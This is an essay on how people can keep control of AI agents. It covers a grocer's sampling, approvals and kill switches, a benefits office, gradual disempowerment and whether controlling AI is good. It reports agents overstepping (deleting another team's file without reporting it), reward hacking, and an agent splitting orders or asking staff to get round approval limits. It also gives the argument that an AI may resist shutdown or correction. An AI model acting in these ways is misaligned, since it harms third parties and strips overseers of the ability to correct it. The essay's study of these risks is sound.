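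Users seem to complain more often about overeager AI agents than about cheating ones. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving outside tests. An AI classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 43.4% as overeagerness, which roughly means doing more than the user wanted. Nobody has verified the reports, and people post about what annoys them, so the figures can't show how common any fault is. Users may also be more likely to notice an agent rewriting files nobody mentioned than a successful cheat.

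### Serving the user at someone else's expense

In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The person who wanted space got it, so we can call the agent misaligned only if we also count the other team's goals.

AI agents can cause harm together even when no single action looks wrong. If a clinic has 100 appointments for 100 patients, and 50 of those patients have AI agents that each book two appointments in case one is inconvenient, the other 50 patients find nothing available. This happens because the agents are perfectly aligned with their own users, so making them more loyal would worsen the shortage.

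An AI product may harm people who never use it. Chin and colleagues cite Karen Hao's argument in *Empire of AI* (2025) that AI companies have achieved their goals partly by exploiting people with much less power, such as the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. A chatbot might suit its users very well without doing anything for those workers.

Professions already limit what their members may do for clients. A lawyer, for example, has to serve the client but may not lie to the court. Similar limits would make sense for AI agents, but somebody has to choose them. If users choose, other people get only as much protection as the users care to give, and if developers choose, a few companies decide what millions of people's agents may do. Laws are a better source for the more serious limits, because the people an agent might harm have at least some say in them. But no legislature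 will write a rule about something as minor as shared storage, so employers will have to set many of the smaller limits.

### Can an AI that does what people intend still reduce their choices?

Even if an AI system harms nobody else and does exactly what its user intends, it may leave the user less able to choose later. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that such systems will tend to do so. By agency they mean people's power to control their present and future goals. They are mainly concerned with AI more intelligent than humans, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

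1. Developers commonly treat an AI system as safe if it does what people intend.
2. People's intentions are not fixed. They depend on people's surroundings, which increasingly include AI.
3. A system that optimises for satisfying intentions can therefore succeed by changing them, or by narrowing the options people consider, and this eventually becomes the simplest solution.
4. Evolution has not given people a reliable warning of this, and they can go on feeling in control after they have lost it.
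5. So systems aligned with intent will tend to reduce human agency, even if they are truthful and don't seek power.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with simulations of agents that learn which actions to recommend. An even simpler example shows the mechanism. An assistant suggests dinner every night from two cuisines, Thai and Indian, which a person enjoys equally. It begins with a score of 0 for both. After each meal, it moves that cuisine's score *V* a tenth of the way towards 1, the person's actual enjoyment:

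*V* ← *V* + 0.1 × (1 − *V*)

The assistant always suggests the cuisine with the higher score. If it happens to pick Thai on the first night, Thai goes up to 0.1 while Indian stays at 0, so it suggests Thai every night after that. After 20 nights, Thai has a score of 0.88 and Indian still has 0. The assistant has never lied and the person has enjoyed every meal, but one random choice has removed Indian food from the suggestions.

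The example also shows a weakness in the third step. If the assistant picked at random one night in ten, it would eventually learn that the person likes both cuisines equally. The narrowing comes from how the assistant learns, which a developer could change while still having it do what people intend. The person can also still order Indian food. They would lose agency only if they forgot that it existed or the restaurants closed.

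One objection is that people intend to keep their ability to choose, so a system that takes it away was never aligned with their intentions. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this and reply that developers must treat preserving agency as a separate and primary goal, since most safety research doesn't include it. This doesn't refute the objection, which is about what people intend, but it is a good practical point. Someone who asks an assistant to sort out a pension isn't thinking about whether they will understand their own finances in ten years, and if nobody thinks about that, the system has no intention to follow.

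The claim that such systems eventually lead to a loss of agency is much less secure. The simulations show that this can happen under certain assumptions, not that it happens to most people who use AI, so "can deplete" would be fairer in the title than "deplete". Evidence about real people is mixed. An algorithmic feed had effects that were hard to undo, but the Norwegian doctors who worked with AI showed no lasting loss of skill.

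Mitelut and colleagues suggest that an AI system able to predict a person's choices above some level, for example 30% accuracy, could be said to pre-empt that person's agency. This can't be right as it stands, because a random guess among three options is correct a third of the time, and knowing what a friend will order for breakfast doesn't take the decision away from them.

As a remedy, they want AI systems to evaluate how their actions affect people's future agency, and they think that AI will increasingly have to make this judgement instead of humans. They admit that modelling the future agency of many people would take a great deal of computing. The greater difficulty is that an AI system would then decide which of a person's abilities are worth protecting. Someone who hates doing tax returns may want to hand them over for life. An assistant that insisted on teaching them tax law would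 preserve that ability by overriding their choice. It could instead tell them what they would no longer be able to check, and then do the tax return.

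## How can an everyday arrangement with AI be set up so that people keep control?

Suppose a grocery shop owner has an AI agent that places 400 orders a week with her suppliers. She doesn't have time to read them all, let alone place them herself. Whether she stays in control of the shop depends largely on what she decides before the agent places its first order.

### The shop and the four conditions

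**Goals.** The owner still decides what kind of shop it is, which suppliers it deals with and how much money it ties up in stock. The agent decides quantities and delivery days, and chooses among the approved suppliers. It can suggest a new product or supplier but can't add one.

**Feedback.** She needs some measurements that don't come from the agent. Its records may show 40 jars of honey as delivered because the invoice listed 40. So every Monday a shop assistant counts twenty products on the shelves. The staff also weigh the food they throw away and write down what customers asked for but couldn't find, which sales figures don't show.

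The owner and the assistant on duty can each stop the agent. They do this by cancelling its payment card and passwords, because typing "stop" works only if the agent obeys. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests that users should always be able to halt either one category of action or the whole agent. Any further agents it has started should stop too.

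Handling 400 orders a week by hand would take more than 33 hours, at five minutes each. The owner and her assistant can spare ten hours, enough for 120 orders. The owner keeps a list of the 120 that matter most, in case she has to withdraw the agent.

**Alignment.** If she judged the agent only by the price it paid per item, it could score very well by buying 600 tins of chickpeas. So she judges it on price, waste and empty shelves together.

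### What a weekly check can find

Any order above £500 waits for the owner's approval. In a typical week, these are the 20 largest of 400 orders. On Fridays she also reads 30 of the other 380, which she picks at random.

Suppose each of those 380 has a 2% chance of being faulty. The chance that all 30 in her sample are fine is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so she finds at least one fault in about 45% of weeks. Over four weeks she reads 120 orders and has about a 91% chance of finding a fault. In that time the agent places about 30 faulty orders. If each costs her £60, she loses about £1,800. A shop with £10,000 in reserve can survive that, so the sample is good enough for mistakes like these.

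Checking a sample of orders each Friday is a poor defence when a single order can do serious harm. Suppose the agent replaces a nut-free sauce with one that contains nuts. Friday's sample of 30 out of 380 orders has about an 8% chance of including that order, and by then somebody may have eaten the sauce. A reviewer who read 150 orders a week would have a 95% chance of noticing a 2% fault rate within the week, but would still miss any particular order about 60% of the time. A fault that can't be left undetected for four weeks needs a check before the order goes out. For example, the ordering software could refuse any substitution for a product with an allergy label until a person has compared the ingredients.

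The £500 limit has a loophole as well. An agent that has found that small orders go through faster may split a £900 order into two of £450, without intending to avoid the owner. A weekly limit for each supplier would close the loophole.

### Tighter rules, fewer responses

One Thursday the dairy's van breaks down. Another dairy could deliver by evening, but it isn't on the approved list, so the shop has no milk. The list makes the agent's purchases fit the owner's goals, but it also prevents the agent from dealing with a disturbance like this breakdown.

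This is the trade-off between variety and alignment that Chin and colleagues discuss. An airline also faces it if it limits its chatbot to quoting the policy. The trade-off isn't universal, since a helper sometimes needs more freedom to be of any use.

The other conditions compete too. Every hour the owner spends reading orders improves her feedback but leaves her less time to talk to customers and think about what the shop should sell.

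She can lose less to this trade-off if the rules depend on the stakes. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope". The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and outside it either passes the decision to someone else or does nothing. In the version for uncertain cases, the agent may take an action only if it is likely enough to meet all the conditions. The required probability never falls as the possible harm rises.

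One simple way to set the threshold is to compare gains and losses. If an order gains *B* when it is right and loses *L* when it is wrong, placing it is better on average than doing nothing when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

For milk from an unfamiliar dairy, *B* and *L* might both be £80, so the agent needs to be only a little more than 50% sure. For unfamiliar baby food, *B* might still be £80 but *L* £7,920, so it needs to be more than 99% sure. This rule would have got the shop its milk. But it relies on a good estimate of *p*, and an overconfident agent won't ask when it should.

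### The control paradox

Di Nucci (2020) begins *The Control Paradox* by noting that people often introduce technology to improve their control over a task, but then fear that software, AI and robots are taking control away from them. Chin and colleagues use "control paradox" more broadly, to mean that more control in one area tends to come with less in another. For example, a manager who dictates how experts must tackle a hard problem may never get a good solution.

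The shop owner has given up control of individual orders but gained control over whether the shelves are full, which resolves much of the paradox. This is a good exchange if full shelves were what she wanted.

Her fear could still be reasonable, because she may need the control she has already given up to recover the rest. An owner who hasn't spoken to a supplier for two years may not know who to call when the agent fails. So before she hands over a task, she should ask what it would take to get it back.

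### Promoting and demoting an agent

The owner can adjust the agent's permissions over time. Chin and colleagues recommend "promoting" AI in small, reversible steps, an idea they base on the Peter principle, the half-serious rule that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. An AI system reaches its "Peter point" when it does a task worse than whatever it replaced, and the organisation should then move it back a step.

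*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a more detailed version, in which the agent has a separate level for each skill and starts by only observing. To go up a level after its first, it needs evidence of competence and a person's recorded approval. If quality falls, the system demotes it automatically. The shop's agent might order tinned food on its own while still only drafting orders for cheese.

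If an agent's fault rate is *q*, the chance that *n* sampled orders are all fine is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. An agent with a fault rate of 9.5% would still get through a week's sample of 30 orders without a fault about 5% of the time, so one clean week shows little. By the same 5% standard, the owner needs about 150 clean orders, or five weeks of samples, to rule out a fault rate of 2%, and about 3,000 orders, or nearly two years of samples, to rule out a rate of one in a thousand. A good record can therefore justify promotion where mistakes are frequent and do little harm, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters.

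Demotion needs less evidence than promotion, because a false alarm only adds a few days of extra approvals for the owner. Suppose she takes back a task whenever she finds two or more faults in a weekly sample of 30. If the fault rate is 2%, she will do this through bad luck in about 12% of weeks, compared with about 82% of weeks if the fault rate is 10%.

Several other proposals take a similar approach. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) combines staged delegation with the ability to roll it back. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires current evidence to justify an agent's authority, however long the agent has held it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds "circuit breakers", which cancel permissions along a chain of agents when one behaves suspiciously.

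These proposals agree, but their agreement doesn't test whether they work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes its own version, "justified delegation", as a way of thinking about the decision, not a measured law. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) leaves the tools for graduated autonomy to future work.

When nobody plans the steps, people may still hand over more control as they get used to an AI. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the time they had used it 750 times, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some had probably moved from approving each action to watching for trouble, which can be sensible. But they may also have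 been setting harder tasks, so the figures don't show that their supervision improved.

Anthropic came closest to a test in a real shop when it let an agent run a small one in its office. *Project Vend* reports that in the first phase, in 2025, the agent was good at finding suppliers but made so many mistakes that the company would not have hired it. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a huge discount.

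For the second phase, Anthropic gave the AI agent running the shop new tools, including one for collecting payment before ordering goods, and a second AI agent as its manager. This time the shop made money, but people could still manipulate the agent and it still ran into legal trouble, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

The experiment supports giving an agent a separate level for each skill, since this one could find suppliers long before it could be trusted to set prices. It can't show which change made the shop profitable, because Anthropic had also switched to newer models. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends changing the model and the surrounding software separately for this reason. When the agent's supplier updates the model, the grocer can similarly hold back new permissions until the agent has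 passed its checks again.

### A fallback that somebody has tried

Chin and colleagues recommend a fallback plan, so that an organisation can still do the work if it withdraws the AI. Shavit and colleagues propose that the agent itself set up a fallback before it acts. In their example, an agent stops after sending two of the five invitations to a meeting, and a script it set up beforehand tells those two people that the meeting may not happen.

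The worst time for the grocer to stop the agent is after it has cancelled one supplier's delivery but before it has ordered from another. She can avoid this gap by having it place the new order first. It should also keep a list of unfinished orders that she can read when the agent is off.

Many fallbacks are too small to cover a complete failure, like the temporary staff who could cover one clinic but not ten. Shavit and colleagues add that it would be hard to persuade a company to pay for extra staff who have nothing to do in an ordinary week. The grocer can't afford extra staff, so she plans to run a reduced shop on her 120 orders.

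She won't know whether the plan works until she tries it, perhaps by turning off the agent for a quiet week twice a year. The first attempt will probably reveal a simple oversight, such as a wholesaler's password that only the agent has.

Fallback plans for AI agents are still mostly proposals. Klarna's return to hiring people shows that it helps to be able to go back to human workers, but we can't judge from one company's recovery how often rehearsing a fallback plan would change the outcome.

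### Three ways of working with AI

A fallback also depends on people who can still do the job. Randazzo and colleagues studied how people divide work with AI when nobody tells them how. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, they gave 244 junior associates and consultants at Boston Consulting Group interview notes, business data and access to GPT-4. The participants had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands should receive investment and justify the choice in a memo to the chief executive.

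Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, who were among the researchers, sort the participants by who chose what to do and who chose how to do it:

| Way of working | Share | Who chose what to do | Who chose how | Effect on skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | The person | Largely the AI | Learned to work with AI and kept their own expertise |
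| Centaurs | 14% | The person | The person | Deepened their own expertise but learned little about AI |
| Self-automators | 27% | The AI | The AI | Gained neither |

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, compares three groups of professionals who used AI to help them recommend a brand. Self-automators typically pasted all the data into a single prompt, and 44% of them accepted the answer without changing anything. Cyborgs argued with the AI and asked it to check its work, but it sometimes persuaded them to accept a wrong answer. Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. One centaur asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in a spreadsheet.

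The study is good evidence that "a human in the loop" can mean very different things, but weaker evidence about what causes people to learn. Participants chose their own way of working, so the centaurs may already have been better analysts, and there were only about 34 of them. The study also covered only one task, with a model that is now old. An employer who orders everyone to work like a centaur might not get the same results.

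The grocer can't work as a centaur on all 400 orders. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that automation seems fine for repetitive, low-risk work. Most of the orders are like that, so the grocer could let the agent order tins and cleaning products, but choose the Christmas range herself, using the agent only for prices and background information.

She could also place all orders with one supplier herself for a week each month. Chin and colleagues recommend regular time without AI, and note that schools teach arithmetic before allowing calculators. Whether this would prevent deskilling is still a guess, since the studies of doctors and of people solving fractions didn't test it.

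A second reason for the owner to order some things herself is to have something to compare the agent with. Without that comparison, she may not notice when it reaches the Peter point, where an agent does worse than what it replaced.

### Actions nobody can undo

Shavit and colleagues argue that some actions, such as a large payment that nobody can reverse, are too important to leave to an agent if there is even a small chance of a mistake. A person should approve them first. Approval works only if few actions require it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve every action stop paying attention to what they approve. A sandbox avoids this, but somebody has to reconfigure it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

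The list of irreversible actions may be short. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it examined were irreversible, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). At that rate, the grocer would have about three actions a week to approve. Her real number is probably higher, because she can't return fresh fish.

She can shorten the list by making more actions reversible. If the agent holds its orders and sends them together at six in the evening, she has a few hours to delete a bad one. The delay matters little for tins but a lot for anything she needs the same day. Shavit and colleagues suggest that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those they approve beforehand.

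They also warn that an agent may get around a restriction by persuading somebody else to act. The shop's agent might email the assistant and ask him to place an order that the software has blocked. The owner's rule should therefore cover the purchase, whoever makes it.

Anthropic has seen approval fatigue in practice. People plausibly stay attentive when they have only a few approvals to give, but Shavit and colleagues say that how to avoid rubber-stamping is an open question.

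### Failures that shrink

None of these measures prevents every failure, so Chin and colleagues aim for failures that people can recover from. They compare this to *Lyapunov stability*. A resting point is stable in this sense if, for any distance you choose, a system that starts close enough to the point always stays within that distance of it.

Suppose the agent's stock records are wrong by 100 items, and each week the error becomes *a* times as large:

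*x*(*t*+1) = *a* · *x*(*t*)

- If the Monday count removes half of the error, *a* = 0.5, and the error goes from 100 to 50, 25 and 12.5.
- If nobody corrects it and nothing makes it worse, *a* = 1, and it stays at 100.
- If the agent bases new orders on its own wrong records, *a* might be 1.2. The error then passes 600 within ten weeks.

The first two cases are both stable by Lyapunov's definition, but the shop recovers only in the first. Chin and colleagues have in mind failures that die away, which is closer to *asymptotic stability*, a stronger property in which the system also returns to its resting point.

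The comparison helps distinguish what feedback does from what limits do. Good feedback shrinks errors, but many systems return to their resting point only if they start close enough to it. A shop that can absorb a loss of £1,800 may go bankrupt if it loses £50,000. Spending limits and approvals are meant to keep any single mistake small enough for the shop to recover through feedback.

The mathematics does not define whose recovery counts. The shop may be trading normally a month after a customer has a fatal reaction to the sauce, so the owner has to ask whether everyone an order could hurt would recover, as well as whether the business would.

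### The same questions in a benefits office

Suppose a government department uses an agent to assess 40,000 benefit claims a week, and 2% of its decisions are wrong. A random sample of 30 would still include a wrong decision in about 45% of weeks, because the chance depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of claims. But the agent makes 800 wrong decisions a week, compared with about eight at the shop. The department can easily check 150 claims a week, which would turn up at least one wrong decision in about 95% of weeks.

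An overall sample can still miss a fault that affects one group. If 1% of applicants have foreign documents, and the agent misreads half of those documents, the error rate across all claims is only 0.5%. A sample of 150 would contain one or two of these applicants. The department should therefore sample such groups separately, as the Dutch authorities could have done before they accused thousands of families of fraud.

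The department has less freedom than the grocer to choose its goals, because the law sets out who qualifies. A target for quick decisions must not become a reason to refuse difficult claims. The department also faces different irreversible mistakes. It can usually recover an overpayment, but a family that loses its income may lose its home before anyone corrects the error. So the department might let the agent approve clear cases by itself, but allow only officials to refuse a claim or accuse someone of fraud.

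If the department has to switch off the agent, it can't limit its service to 120 claimants of its choosing. As a fallback, it could keep paying existing claimants last month's amount for a few weeks and correct the differences later.

Someone who is refused a benefit can't try another benefits office the way a dissatisfied customer can try another shop. Di Nucci sees a related problem in politics, according to The Living Library's description of his book. Citizens delegate power to representatives to be governed better, and many then feel they have lost it. An AI agent that assesses claims puts one more step between voters and the decision. Claimants therefore need to be able to appeal a refusal to an official with the time and authority to change it. The department also needs to review some refusals that nobody challenged, since people who give up don't appear in the appeal figures.

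*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* draws on earlier research to warn that human oversight is often designed into a system but not exercised in practice. The department could test its own oversight by adding some deliberately wrong refusals for invented claimants to the officials' queue and counting how many the officials overturn.

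## Can people keep control of their affairs without control over AI?

The grocer can cancel her agent's payment card, and the benefits office can refer a refusal to an official. Both measures work well against an agent that makes mistakes, but they would do little against an AI system that was trying to keep its access and was capable enough to succeed.

### An AI that resists correction

Many researchers therefore think that control over AI has to come first. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom had already made the general point in *Superintelligence* that more resources and less interference will usually make an AI's final goal easier to reach, whatever that goal is.

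As an objection to starting from people's own goals, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI system whose goals conflict with people's has a reason to stop them from correcting it.
2. If it is capable enough, it will succeed.
3. People could then achieve only the goals that it allowed.
4. So unless people can be sure of such a system's goals, they can't be in control of their affairs without control over the system.

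An AI like this would break all four conditions at once. It could stop people from setting goals, by persuasion or by force. It could falsify what they see and block their actions, so their control loops would fail. By assumption, it can do more than they can counter, and its goals conflict with theirs. A fallback plan wouldn't help if the AI could disable it too.

People could lose control even if the AI never acted. Suppose it could block any government decision but happens to approve of everything the government wants this year. Every policy succeeds, so *f* returns yes for each one. Like the student whose adviser hid other careers from her, the government controls whether it achieves its current goals but lacks control in general, because it would fail if it wanted something the AI opposed. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argued that a slave with a kind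 master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will.

The first two steps may not hold, because an AI might have goals that fit people's and so have no reason to resist. But developers can't yet guarantee that. On 29 November 2026, the heads of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). They added that no reliable evidence suggests today's safety techniques would be enough for more capable systems. The letter doesn't show that AI will resist people, but it does mean that nobody can rule this out by pointing to how a developer trained a model, which is all the fourth step requires.

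### Is a hostile AI just a very large disturbance?

Chin and colleagues have a brief reply. In the extreme case they describe, AI adds so much variety to the environment that no human system can cope. People then lose control of the systems they already have, such as food supply and government, and can't use them to pursue what they care about. On this view, a takeover is the same failure as a blizzard overwhelming a small heater, but on a much larger scale.

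This description is accurate but incomplete, because an opponent, unlike the weather, chooses disturbances in order to defeat its target. Suppose a hospital can deal with 99 out of 100 equally likely kinds of emergency. It copes 99% of the time if emergencies come at random, but fails every time if an opponent who knows its one weakness chooses the emergency. The hospital's variety and the number of possible disturbances are the same in both cases.

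Chin and colleagues mention this gap. They leave to further work the situations in which others react to what an entity does, which game theory studies. In their conclusion, they also accept the objection's main claim that if AI could completely undermine human oversight, no amount of control over our own systems would let us achieve our goals. So their reply restates the objection in the language of cybernetics. They present their approach as an addition to work on constraining AI, and it is more convincing as an addition than as a replacement.

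However, the objection applies only to AI that is both able and willing to defeat people. The software that priced a book about flies at $23 million was neither, so control over superintelligence would not have helped the two booksellers.

Control over AI also depends partly on people's control of their own affairs. A country might let an AI system schedule every operation, order every drug and run the ambulance service until nobody remembers how to do these things without it. Turning the system off would then kill patients within hours, so a health minister who had an off switch and suspected that something was wrong would probably wait for more evidence before using it. If the country could run its hospitals without the system for a month, the minister could turn it off on suspicion alone.

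### Losing influence without a break-out

The health minister could reach that position without any AI trying to bring it about. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 machine learning conference paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same could happen to all of humanity. They call this process *gradual disempowerment*.

Their argument starts from the reasons why large institutions serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are part of the explanation. But institutions have also needed people to work, pay taxes, fight, and keep offices running, and this gave even badly governed people some leverage. AI could remove that need in several places:

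- **The economy.** Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better. Wages become a smaller share of income, so what workers want, and what they can afford to buy, matters less to firms.
- **The state.** Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits, and AI does more of the work of officials, police and soldiers. A government then needs less cooperation from its citizens.
- **Culture.** AI produces more of what people read, watch and talk to. Ideas can then spread because they do well in channels that AI runs, whether or not they are good for people. One such idea might be that people should hand over more decisions.

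Each change makes the others harder to correct. Companies that earn most of a country's income can lobby against taxes on AI. A government that doesn't depend on wages for tax revenue has less reason to protect them. If most of what people read treats these changes as normal, fewer people will object.

Workers can lose leverage over a government when it relies less on taxing their work. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on work and a tenth of workers strike for a year, it loses about 8% of its revenue, which it can't ignore. If those taxes supply only 10% of revenue, the same strike costs it 1%, even if the strikers are just as determined and the law on strikes hasn't changed.

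Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. An AI system that does a tax office's work as intended still makes the office less dependent on its staff. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's disempowerment, and that it could even end in human extinction, since keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources. They make more modest suggestions, which according to Chin and colleagues include measuring how far disempowerment has gone, limiting AI's influence, and increasing people's influence.

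States with oil offer a partial test, because they too can raise money without taxing many workers. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields, and has remained one. The comparison gives some support to the idea that governments listen less to people they don't need, but doesn't suggest that this is inevitable. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, so the comparison can't show what happens when that need disappears too.

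### Would people let it happen?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts part of this story. He argues that it points strongly to some people gaining a great deal of economic power over others, but not to humans in general losing economic power to AI. People could own the AI companies and live on the profits. If they kept their money, they would probably keep their cultural influence too, because they would still decide what to pay for even if AI supplied most of the culture. Those who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would learn from their example.

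There are two good replies to this. First, culture shapes what people want, so whoever supplies it also affects the demand for it. Second, living on investments is riskier than living on wages, because a worker who loses all her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing to fall back on. If nearly everyone lived like the pensioner, they would all depend on the state to enforce their property rights, at a time when the state needed them less.

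Davidson could answer that property already depends on the state, and that owners would use AI to protect their interests. That seems right for people who own a lot. But most people own little, and knowing that humans in general still held power would not comfort them much.

Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which is that the story is too mechanical. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, and nobody organises effectively against them. Judging by history, people will interpret what is happening and argue and fight over it, which can slow a technology down or change its direction. Beliefs alone can have large effects, as when customers who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that comes from people expecting very advanced AI, possibly before it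 exists. A warning about disempowerment could therefore provoke resistance that prevents it.

People would probably resist, but they might not succeed, because strikes, boycotts and votes work best while somebody still needs the people taking part. They are much more likely to succeed if they start early than if they wait until the harm is obvious.

British history suggests that a large shift of power is likely to be noisy, as Jedlička expects, but that people who see it coming and fight it can still lose. The UK's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has no say in what it collects. The royal name can obscure a loss of power that kings noticed and resisted. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament, which had him executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. The kings lost partly because they couldn't govern for long without money that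 Parliament controlled.

People's control over their affairs is already limited. Even if most citizens of a democracy wanted a particular company to switch off a particular data centre, they couldn't reliably make it happen today. Courts, property rights and slow legislatures would stand in the way, often for good reasons. Gradual disempowerment would therefore mean a decline in control, with the probability *p*(*g*, *s*) falling for many widely shared goals and continuing to fall when people tried to raise it. Nobody has measured whether this is happening. The economic part of the argument seems plausible, since firms have an incentive to use cheaper labour. The claim that the loss would be permanent and worldwide needs much more support than it has, because it requires every attempt at correction to fail in every country.

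### When competition rewards handing work over

Chin and colleagues describe gradual loss of control as the combined result of many local, often rational decisions to delegate. If each decision is rational, can individuals and firms avoid that result by being careful?

Suppose two courier firms, A and B, both use AI to plan their routes. Each also employs dispatchers who could plan the routes by hand if the AI failed.

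- Each firm makes £8 million a year before paying its dispatchers, who cost £2 million.
- A firm that dismisses its dispatchers while its rival keeps them can cut its prices, which shifts £2 million of profit from the rival to itself.
- AI failures cost a firm without dispatchers £1 million a year on average if its rival can carry its parcels, but £3 million if both firms are stuck.

This gives the following profits, in millions of pounds, with A's first:

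| | B keeps its dispatchers | B dismisses them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its dispatchers** | 6, 6 | 4, 9 |
| **A dismisses them** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

Firm A makes more money by dismissing its dispatchers, whether B keeps its own (£9 million instead of £6 million) or dismisses them (£5 million instead of £4 million). The same is true for B, so both firms dismiss their dispatchers and make £5 million each, although they would have made £6 million each if both had kept them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms understand the risk of deskilling, and more warnings about it would not change their payoffs.

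The result depends on how much AI failures cost and who bears that cost. If failures cost only £1 million even when both firms were stuck, both would make £7 million without dispatchers and would be right to do without them. If failures cost a firm £5 million whatever its rival did, each firm would keep its dispatchers without being told to. Klarna is closer to this second case, since its cuts hurt its own service. Competition is a problem mainly where rivals, customers or the public bear too much of the cost of a firm's decision.

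Firms can sometimes solve the problem themselves. Suppose A and B expect to compete for many years, and each would respond to the other's dismissals by permanently dismissing its own dispatchers. Both firms then do better financially by keeping their dispatchers, as long as each values next year's profit at three-quarters or more of this year's, which most stable firms do. This works less well with fifty couriers than with two, and a new firm can enter the market without having hired a dispatcher. An explicit agreement between competitors to keep up their staffing costs might also break competition law.

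A regulator could instead require every courier to have a working fallback and fine those that don't. In the example, any fine above £3 million makes keeping the dispatchers the better choice whatever the other firm does. The fine would leave both firms better off, and the regulator wouldn't need to control the AI.

Individuals face a milder form of this pressure. A translator who writes her own first drafts to stay in practice may lose clients to colleagues who let AI write theirs. She can practice in the evenings instead, but that gets harder as her competitors get faster. Most people are freer to do without AI where they aren't competing, such as in managing the family budget.

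For states, falling behind could mean defeat in war. Chin and colleagues compare the rush to use AI in military decisions with the nuclear arms race, in which each side's effort to be safer put everyone at more risk. They point out that the threat may be partly imaginary, and that the companies selling the tools have a reason to exaggerate it. A government that wrongly believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma will act as if it is, and its rival may then do the same. In that case, openness about what each side is doing could help, even if neither side's interests changed.

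AI companies also face competitive pressure to hand work over to AI, including the work of building AI. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September 2026 at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting their shares in the company. A company that had people check everything its agents did would fall behind one that didn't. The first company might be willing to slow down if it could be sure the others would too.

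### Is control over AI always good?

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that people should control AI where they can. The philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned this in 2022. Control over oneself is usually good, and many philosophers have valued it for its own sake, but control over another person is usually bad, and in the extreme case it is slavery. So whether a form of control is good depends partly on who would be controlling whom, or what.

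Nyholm thinks control over AI resembles self-control when the AI works as an extension of what a person or an organisation is doing. A hospital that keeps its diagnostic software in check, for example, is managing its own conduct. But if an AI system were a person, full control over it would be wrong, and giving up control might be dangerous. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons, but he thinks a weaker form of this dilemma still arises, because dominating a robot that looks and behaves like a human can symbolise dominating a human. He therefore advises against making humanoid robots without a strong reason, such as their use in therapy.

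In a reply published in 2023, Daniela Vacek pointed out that hardly anybody wants *complete* control. Someone who had to direct everything an AI system did would benefit little from its intelligence. People want "considerable" control, enough for the purpose. Considerable control over other people is often acceptable. A teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class, and the leader of a research project may insist that its members meet their deadlines. These roles also limit the control they allow, so the teacher may not choose the pupil's friends.

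Vacek's answer works well for the AI agents firms use now. A grocer who cancels her agent's passwords is exercising the sort of control an employer has over the company card. The answer is less complete for an AI that really was a person. People accept control by employers and teachers partly because it ends when employees resign or pupils grow up. An AI system that had interests of its own and could never leave would be in a worse position than an employee or a pupil. That would be a reason not to build such a system, or to look after it well if somebody did, but it wouldn't make it safe to let the system do whatever it liked.

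Nyholm's question also applies to AI that nobody would call a person. A government with perfect control over an AI system that monitors its opponents can use the system to take away their control over their own affairs. Control over AI is valuable to the people who hold it, and to others only to the extent that the holders serve them or answer to them.

### What governments mean by control

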